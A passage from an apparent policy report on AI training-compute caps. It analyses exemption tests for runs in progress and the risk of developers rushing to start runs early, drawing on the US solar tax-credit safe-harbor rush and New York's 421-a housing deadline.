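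The permit requirement is hard to apply to training runs. Developers do not need a permit to train a large model, so they have no official approval to rely on. Under California's approach, all three invented runs would probably fail the test. If a country began to license large runs before it adopted a cap, a licence could serve as that approval.

Developers can put their chips to other work, so money spent on chips is weak evidence of hardship from the cap. But compute already used on a model can't be recovered, which is a reason to measure compute instead of total spending.

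Legislators could also count only compute spent in good faith. If the government published its proposal 30 days before the cutoff date, they might ignore training done after the announcement. Run A's share would then be 60% instead of 80%, Run B's would be 7%, and Run C would not have begun by then.

A test with many factors is too slow for training runs. Courts can take years to weigh a builder's conduct, and construction can resume if the builder wins. A training run would either finish before the judgment or stop for so long that newer methods had overtaken it. A cap needs a numerical rule that officials can apply within days, even if the rule treats some developers harshly.

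### Elapsed time and registration as alternatives

Instead of measuring compute, legislators could count the days since the run began or accept any run the developer had registered. The table assumes that all three developers had filed their plans.

| Test on the cutoff date | Run A | Run B | Run C | How a developer could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP used | Passes | Passes | Fails | Count earlier work as part of the run |
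| Half of planned total used | Passes | Fails | Fails | Declare a smaller total |
| 60 days since first step | Passes | Fails | Fails | Train slowly on a few chips |
| Plan registered | Passes | Passes | Passes | Register many possible runs |

Elapsed time is simpler to check, since regulators need only proof of when the first training step happened, but it is a poor measure of commitment. A developer could spend about $6 million to train on 2,000 H100 chips for 60 days, then move the checkpoint to a full cluster. Those 60 days would use about as much compute as a hypothetical run uses in five hours.

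One advantage of testing elapsed time instead is that it does not penalise a developer for pausing. A hypothetical run that began 80 days before the cutoff date would have used 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A two-week safety pause just before the cutoff would reduce that by 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.32 × 10^27, so the run would fail a 50% spent-compute test. Legislators could correct this by giving credit for documented safety pauses, though developers would then have a reason to describe every delay as one.

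Registration has a precedent in Washington State, where a builder's rights generally vest when it files a complete permit application that meets the rules in force. In *Hull v. Hunt* (1958), the state's Supreme Court preferred this fixed date to deciding case by case when a builder had spent a substantial amount. It thought the cost of preparing plans would deter most frivolous applications. That safeguard would be weak for training runs, because a developer can draft plans for ten large models at almost no cost.

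Registration is more useful when combined with a spent-compute test. A developer that registers its plan when the run starts commits to a total compute figure before it knows what share of that total it will need to have used. The compute used by the cutoff date then shows whether the developer acted on the plan.

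## Launching large runs early in order to qualify

If a completion allowance covers only runs that have begun, or used a certain amount of compute, by a cutoff date, developers who learn of the date in time can start runs they would otherwise have started later or never. Few sources directly address this problem. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, discusses secret training, countries that refuse to join and pauses that end too soon, but not a rush to launch runs beforehand. The best evidence comes from simple arithmetic and from two rushes to start construction in the United States, one on solar and wind farms and the other on apartment blocks in New York.

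### What an early start is worth

Starting a run before the cutoff date is like buying a financial option, which gives its owner a right to do something later but no duty to do it. The developer pays to qualify, waits to see what the law says, and finishes the run only if that still looks worthwhile. An early start pays if

chance that the allowance applies × (value of finishing − remaining cost) > cost of qualifying + value of other uses of the chips.

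The value of finishing a run is how much more the finished model is worth than what the developer would have without the allowance. The chance of being allowed to finish is below 100% because legislators may drop the allowance from the final law or a regulator may reject the run.

At $2 an hour for an H100-class chip and 40% utilisation, each of the three hypothetical runs costs about $4.2 billion. The $2 rental price already includes what the chips could earn from another customer, so the last term of the formula covers only earnings above that price. The table assumes that finishing a run is worth $6 billion. An earlier example used $3 billion, which would not justify starting a new run.

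| Test | Training needed | Cost of qualifying | Remaining cost | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of planned total | 7.5 days | $0.21 billion | $4.0 billion | 10% |
| 20% | 30 days | $0.84 billion | $3.4 billion | 32% |
| 50% | 75 days | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 54% |

A developer that put its chance of being allowed to finish at 20% would start a run under the 5% test but not under the other two. If the chips could earn $2.50 an hour elsewhere, the break-even chance would rise to 25% for the 5% test and 77% for the 50% test.

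The table also overstates the risk of the start that uses the least compute. After 7.5 days a run has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so under a cap of 10^27 a developer refused an allowance could continue to the cap and still have a useful model. It would lose much more under the 50% test, because its run would already be at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP and have to stop without a cooldown.

A developer that starts early has to use older methods. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP that starts 90 days early will produce a model about as capable as a run of 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP that starts on schedule. Many developers would accept this loss of capability, because 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP is still more than twice the cap. A developer in a hurry may also skip safety work that it would otherwise do before training.

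### How much notice developers need

A run that trains at a constant speed for a planned T days has used N/T of its planned compute after N days. If a cap is announced N days before it takes effect, a developer that is ready to start immediately can therefore meet any exemption threshold up to N/T. With 90 days' notice and a 150-day run, that is 60%. If the exemption required 50% of planned compute, a run begun the day after the announcement would qualify with two weeks to spare.

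If the developer needs 30 days to prepare, it can complete only 40% of the run. If it can start immediately and doubles its chips, it can finish the whole run in 75 days and won't need an allowance.

Raising the required share makes qualifying more expensive, but it also leads developers to use more compute before the cutoff date. Suppose three developers are ready to start. To qualify under a 5% test, they need a combined 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $630 million. Under a 50% test, they need 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would cost $6.3 billion, and the last third of that compute would take their models above the cap before it takes effect. Fewer developers would take that risk, but those that did would have stronger models on the cutoff date and more reason to lobby for permission to finish.

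A treaty can give developers years of notice before a cap takes effect. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a nuclear weapons treaty, in 1991 and that it entered into force only in 1994. In three years, a developer could complete seven 150-day runs in a row. If the notice is at least as long as the run, a share test cannot exclude a developer that is ready to start when the notice is given.

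### Token starts, inflated plans and spare runs

If a run qualifies once it has completed 5% of its planned training, a developer planning a 150-day run on 100 trillion tokens could qualify by training for 7.5 days on 5 trillion tokens. It could do this before it had finished collecting the rest of its data.

A developer can also start a real run but exaggerate its planned total. In 90 days, one of the invented clusters uses 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. Under a 5% test, that would be enough to qualify a filed plan of up to 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP, twelve times the size of the invented runs. At the same speed, that plan would take almost five years to complete. Under a 50% test, the same 90 days would qualify a plan of only up to 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

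If the threshold for qualifying is low, a developer might start several runs, later choose the most promising one to finish, and perhaps sell the others. One cluster could qualify three designs in about three weeks for $630 million, or twelve in 90 days. With a 50% threshold, the same cluster could qualify only one run of this size in 90 days.

The most difficult case is a real run that the developer starts early, for example in December instead of March. The developer always meant to train this model, but if it had waited until March, the cap would have stopped the run at 10^27 FLOP. Finishing the run adds 2 × 10^27 FLOP above the cap, as much as finishing one that began as a token start. Regulators also can't easily prove why a developer chose a particular date, so rules about what developers do will work better than rules about their motives.

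### The rush to begin wind and solar projects

The US deadline of 4 July 2026 for wind and solar tax credits is a good test of the model because developers could qualify by starting construction. The credits were worth at least 30% of a project's cost, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush*. While developers could still qualify by spending 5% of the cost, doing so could be worthwhile with a chance of success as low as one in six, even if a failed attempt lost all the money spent.

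The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that developers qualified 216 to 240 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity between mid-2024 and the deadline. The trade association SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review* says the country installed 43.2 GW in 2025. At that rate, developers qualified at least five years' worth of construction in about two years.

St. John (2026) reports in *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump's obstacle course for tax credits* that 61% of the qualifying solar capacity had already secured its status when the law setting the deadline was signed in July 2025. That leaves roughly 84 to 94 GW for the following year. Andy Moon, who runs a company that trades tax credits, told St. John that large developers "raced to safe-harbor as much as they could" once they saw the change coming. He knew of some that had qualified 10 to 15 GW each. Some of the early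 projects would surely have started anyway, but even a cutoff on the day the law was signed would have come too late to prevent much of the rush.

Solar developers did not have to build much to qualify for tax credits. They aimed to drive 10% to 20% of a solar farm's steel piles, or to finish digging its foundations, according to pv magazine's *Navigating the OBBBA cliff for solar tax credits* (2026). They could also count factory work on a custom transformer under a binding contract. But transformers were in short supply and financiers were wary of weak claims, Norman reports in *US solar developers are getting creative—and risky—ahead of the safe harbour deadline* (2026).

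An investor told St. John that large firms could later move a transformer from a delayed project to one on schedule, or sell it. This resembles starting several training runs and keeping one. A compute rule could be stricter, because compute used to train one model does not carry over to an unrelated one. The investor also said that smaller firms found it harder to bear the cost and risk of qualifying. Revel Energy, a commercial solar developer in California, qualified about 10 projects, although it usually does 15 a year.

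The rule also drew effort away from finishing projects. Utility-scale solar installations fell by nearly 40% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. SEIA says the new timetable made it less urgent to connect projects by the end of the year and more urgent to begin new ones. Installations then recovered, reaching 9.6 GW in the second quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026* (2026), which gives these figures, describes a race to complete projects that had qualified.

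It is too early to know how many of the projects will be completed, since most have until about 2030. SEIA expects some to drop out and forecasts total solar additions of roughly 44 GW a year through 2031, about the same as in 2025. Developers therefore qualified projects for the credits much faster than they are expected to build them. St. John also cites a trade group's count of 59.5 GW of projects facing delays, though some of these may not have qualified for the credits.

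The totals depend on what each source counts. Morning Energy's *Paper Anniversary* (2026), a note by an energy analyst, puts solar and wind capacity under construction at 133.8 GW just after the deadline. Latitude Media reports a late-2025 count of about 33 GW, which includes only qualified projects due to open by the end of 2028. The type of project is sometimes unclear too. Besides 16 GW of onshore wind that had qualified, S&P Global lists 7 GW of offshore wind, while St. John describes another 7 GW as onshore projects still in development. None of these sources separates projects begun early from those that would have begun anyway, and electricity demand was rising at the same time.

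### Foundations in New York

New York City's 421-a programme gave developers of new apartment buildings a long exemption from property tax. Developers had to lay a building's foundation footings by 15 June 2022 to qualify before the programme expired, according to ANHD's *Real Estate Developers Already Worrying About 421a Expiring Next Year* (2021), which describes a rush of applications almost a year before that date.

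Building permits rose sharply in the first half of 2022. Queens Post reported 2,678 homes permitted in January and February combined, and 4,091 in March alone. The total for the half-year was about 58,600, according to the NYC Department of City Planning's *New Housing Permits in the First Half of 2022* (2022). That was nearly as many as the 60,500 permitted in all of 2015, when an earlier version of the exemption was about to expire. In the second quarter of 2015, the city authorised 33,910 homes, over five times the number in the first quarter, according to the Furman Center's *New York City's Building Permits Spike Ahead of 421-a Deadline* (2015).

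Small buildings provide a rough control group because they were ineligible for the exemption. The Furman Center's *State of the City 2022* reports that permits for homes in buildings with one to four units fell by 15.8% in 2022, to 922. Permits for homes in buildings with 50 or more units rose by 233.9%, from about 17,200 to 57,570. Small and large buildings differ in other ways, but a general housing boom would probably have raised permits for both.

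Developers who get a permit may not lay a foundation in time, and even those who do may not finish the building. One developer completed the footings for a 1,300-home project in Queens in 2022 and got city approval for the housing that October. It then mothballed the site because the project was unlikely to meet the completion deadline, according to The Real Deal's *Housing deal could rescue Halletts North, other stalled projects* (2024).

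That deadline gave developers four years. The planning department says that developers normally complete 80% to 90% of permitted projects within four years, but it expected a lower share this time because of high interest rates and limited construction capacity. In April 2024 the state moved the deadline from June 2026 to June 2031. Developers of 740 projects with 78,861 homes then filed to use the extension, according to *The Impact of the 421a Extension* (2024) by REBNY, the city's real-estate industry body.

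The completion rate for the 2022 rush can't be calculated from these filings, because the list contains duplicates, some developers may have filed as a precaution, and the New York State Senate says the extension covers projects begun at any time from 2016 to the June 2022 deadline. The earlier rush offers some evidence that many hurried starts were genuine. The New York City Comptroller found that developers got permits for about three times the usual number of homes in 2015 and that completions stayed high afterwards.

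The extension also shows how hard it is to keep a completion deadline once many projects are stalled. New York did limit the extension by excluding projects that used two of the weaker affordability options, as the law firm Kramer Levin explains. A government could face similar pressure from AI developers with unfinished models, especially if it had let them spend billions of dollars to qualify.

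In both cases the government had once wanted the projects built, so a rush brought some benefits. Dana (1995), in *Natural Preservation and the Race to Develop*, examines a closer parallel, in which landowners build before a conservation rule can stop them. This race is itself harmful because it leaves society less time to decide what to protect. A rush to train large models could likewise produce them before legislators had decided whether to allow them. Paying landowners for their losses would give them less reason to hurry, though Kaplow's objection to compensation applies here too.

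### What would limit a rush in AI

A solar company can start work on dozens of sites at once, but few AI developers could find 580,000 H100-class chips and 580 megawatts of power within 90 days. Chips ordered after the announcement might not arrive in time, and a new site would also need transformers, which can take years to arrive, according to pv magazine. Most early runs would therefore have to use existing clusters, taking chips from customers or other training.

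The time needed to prepare a run would also limit developers. In Erben and colleagues' timetable, a developer still designing its model is one to three months from training. With 90 days' notice, it would have at most about 60 days to train, enough to pass a 40% test. A developer already doing small trial runs is two to six weeks from training and could reach between 32% and 51%, so only developers that were nearly ready could pass a 50% test.

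These limits have little effect if the rule requires only a nominal start. They also weaken if developers expect a cap and have a design, a dataset and a cluster ready for the announcement.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to set the cutoff date before the announcement, which leaves developers no time to react. A cutoff on the date the cap takes effect would leave them the most time. But an early cutoff excludes developers who started in good faith between the cutoff and the announcement, and it can't prevent a rush by those who expected the cap, as many solar developers expected the end of their credits.

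The notice given before a cap takes effect can at least be short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already require companies to slow down with "little setup time". With a week's notice, a developer ready to start immediately could complete only 4.7% of a 150-day run before the cap. The paper's simplest proposal is a temporary pause, enforced for example by making companies use all their compute to run models instead of training them. Under such a pause, starting a run early would not entitle a developer to continue it.

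A completion deadline also reduces the value of an early start. If developers get N days' notice and an exempt run must end within D days of the cutoff date, a run begun on the day of the announcement can last N + D days. The invented runs need 50 days to reach the cap, so if N + D is 50 or less, a developer that starts after the announcement gains nothing from the allowance unless it trains faster, for example by using more chips. Ten days' notice and a 30-day deadline would allow only 40 days. With 90 days' notice and the same deadline, the run could last 120 days and reach 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But the shorter timetable would also stop a run begun in good faith, like Run B, well before its planned end.

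Requiring continuous training would make spare runs expensive. If each run had to train at close to its planned speed, keeping three going would take three clusters, each costing about $28 million a day. An exception for safety pauses would still allow some abuse.

Legislators could instead allow each developer only one exempt run and forbid its sale. That would discourage developers from starting extra runs just to qualify, but it wouldn't stop them from exaggerating the planned size of a single run. It would also force a company with two real runs to abandon one. Other companies might try to qualify more runs through subsidiaries or partners, so the limit would have to apply jointly to all companies under common control.

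A charge on compute above the cap would make developers pay for the option when they used it. Charging $1 for every 10^18 FLOP used above the cap after the cutoff date would add about 70% to the cost of this compute. If finishing were worth $6 billion, a run that had just passed a 5% test would owe $2 billion to finish, which would cancel almost all the expected gain. Under a 50% test, the charge would be $1.5 billion, and the break-even chance would rise from 54% to 88%. Run A would owe only $600 million and would probably still finish.

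The right charge is hard to set because legislators do not know what a finished model is worth to its developer. Measurement errors would also change what a developer pays. If a developer's method understated the compute used in a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run by a factor of 1.4, a $2 billion charge would fall to $1.1 billion. Any charge also favours companies that can afford it, and a charge makes little sense if the cap exists to prevent a catastrophe.

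If a cap makes no allowance for runs in progress, developers gain nothing by merely starting a run before it takes effect, but they still gain by finishing one. With 90 days' notice, a developer would need about 970,000 H100-class chips to complete one of the hypothetical runs in time, and very few could find that many. With 150 days' notice, it could finish on its original cluster. A strict cap therefore discourages early launches only if the notice is short, but short notice also leaves the largest number of honest developers with unfinished runs.
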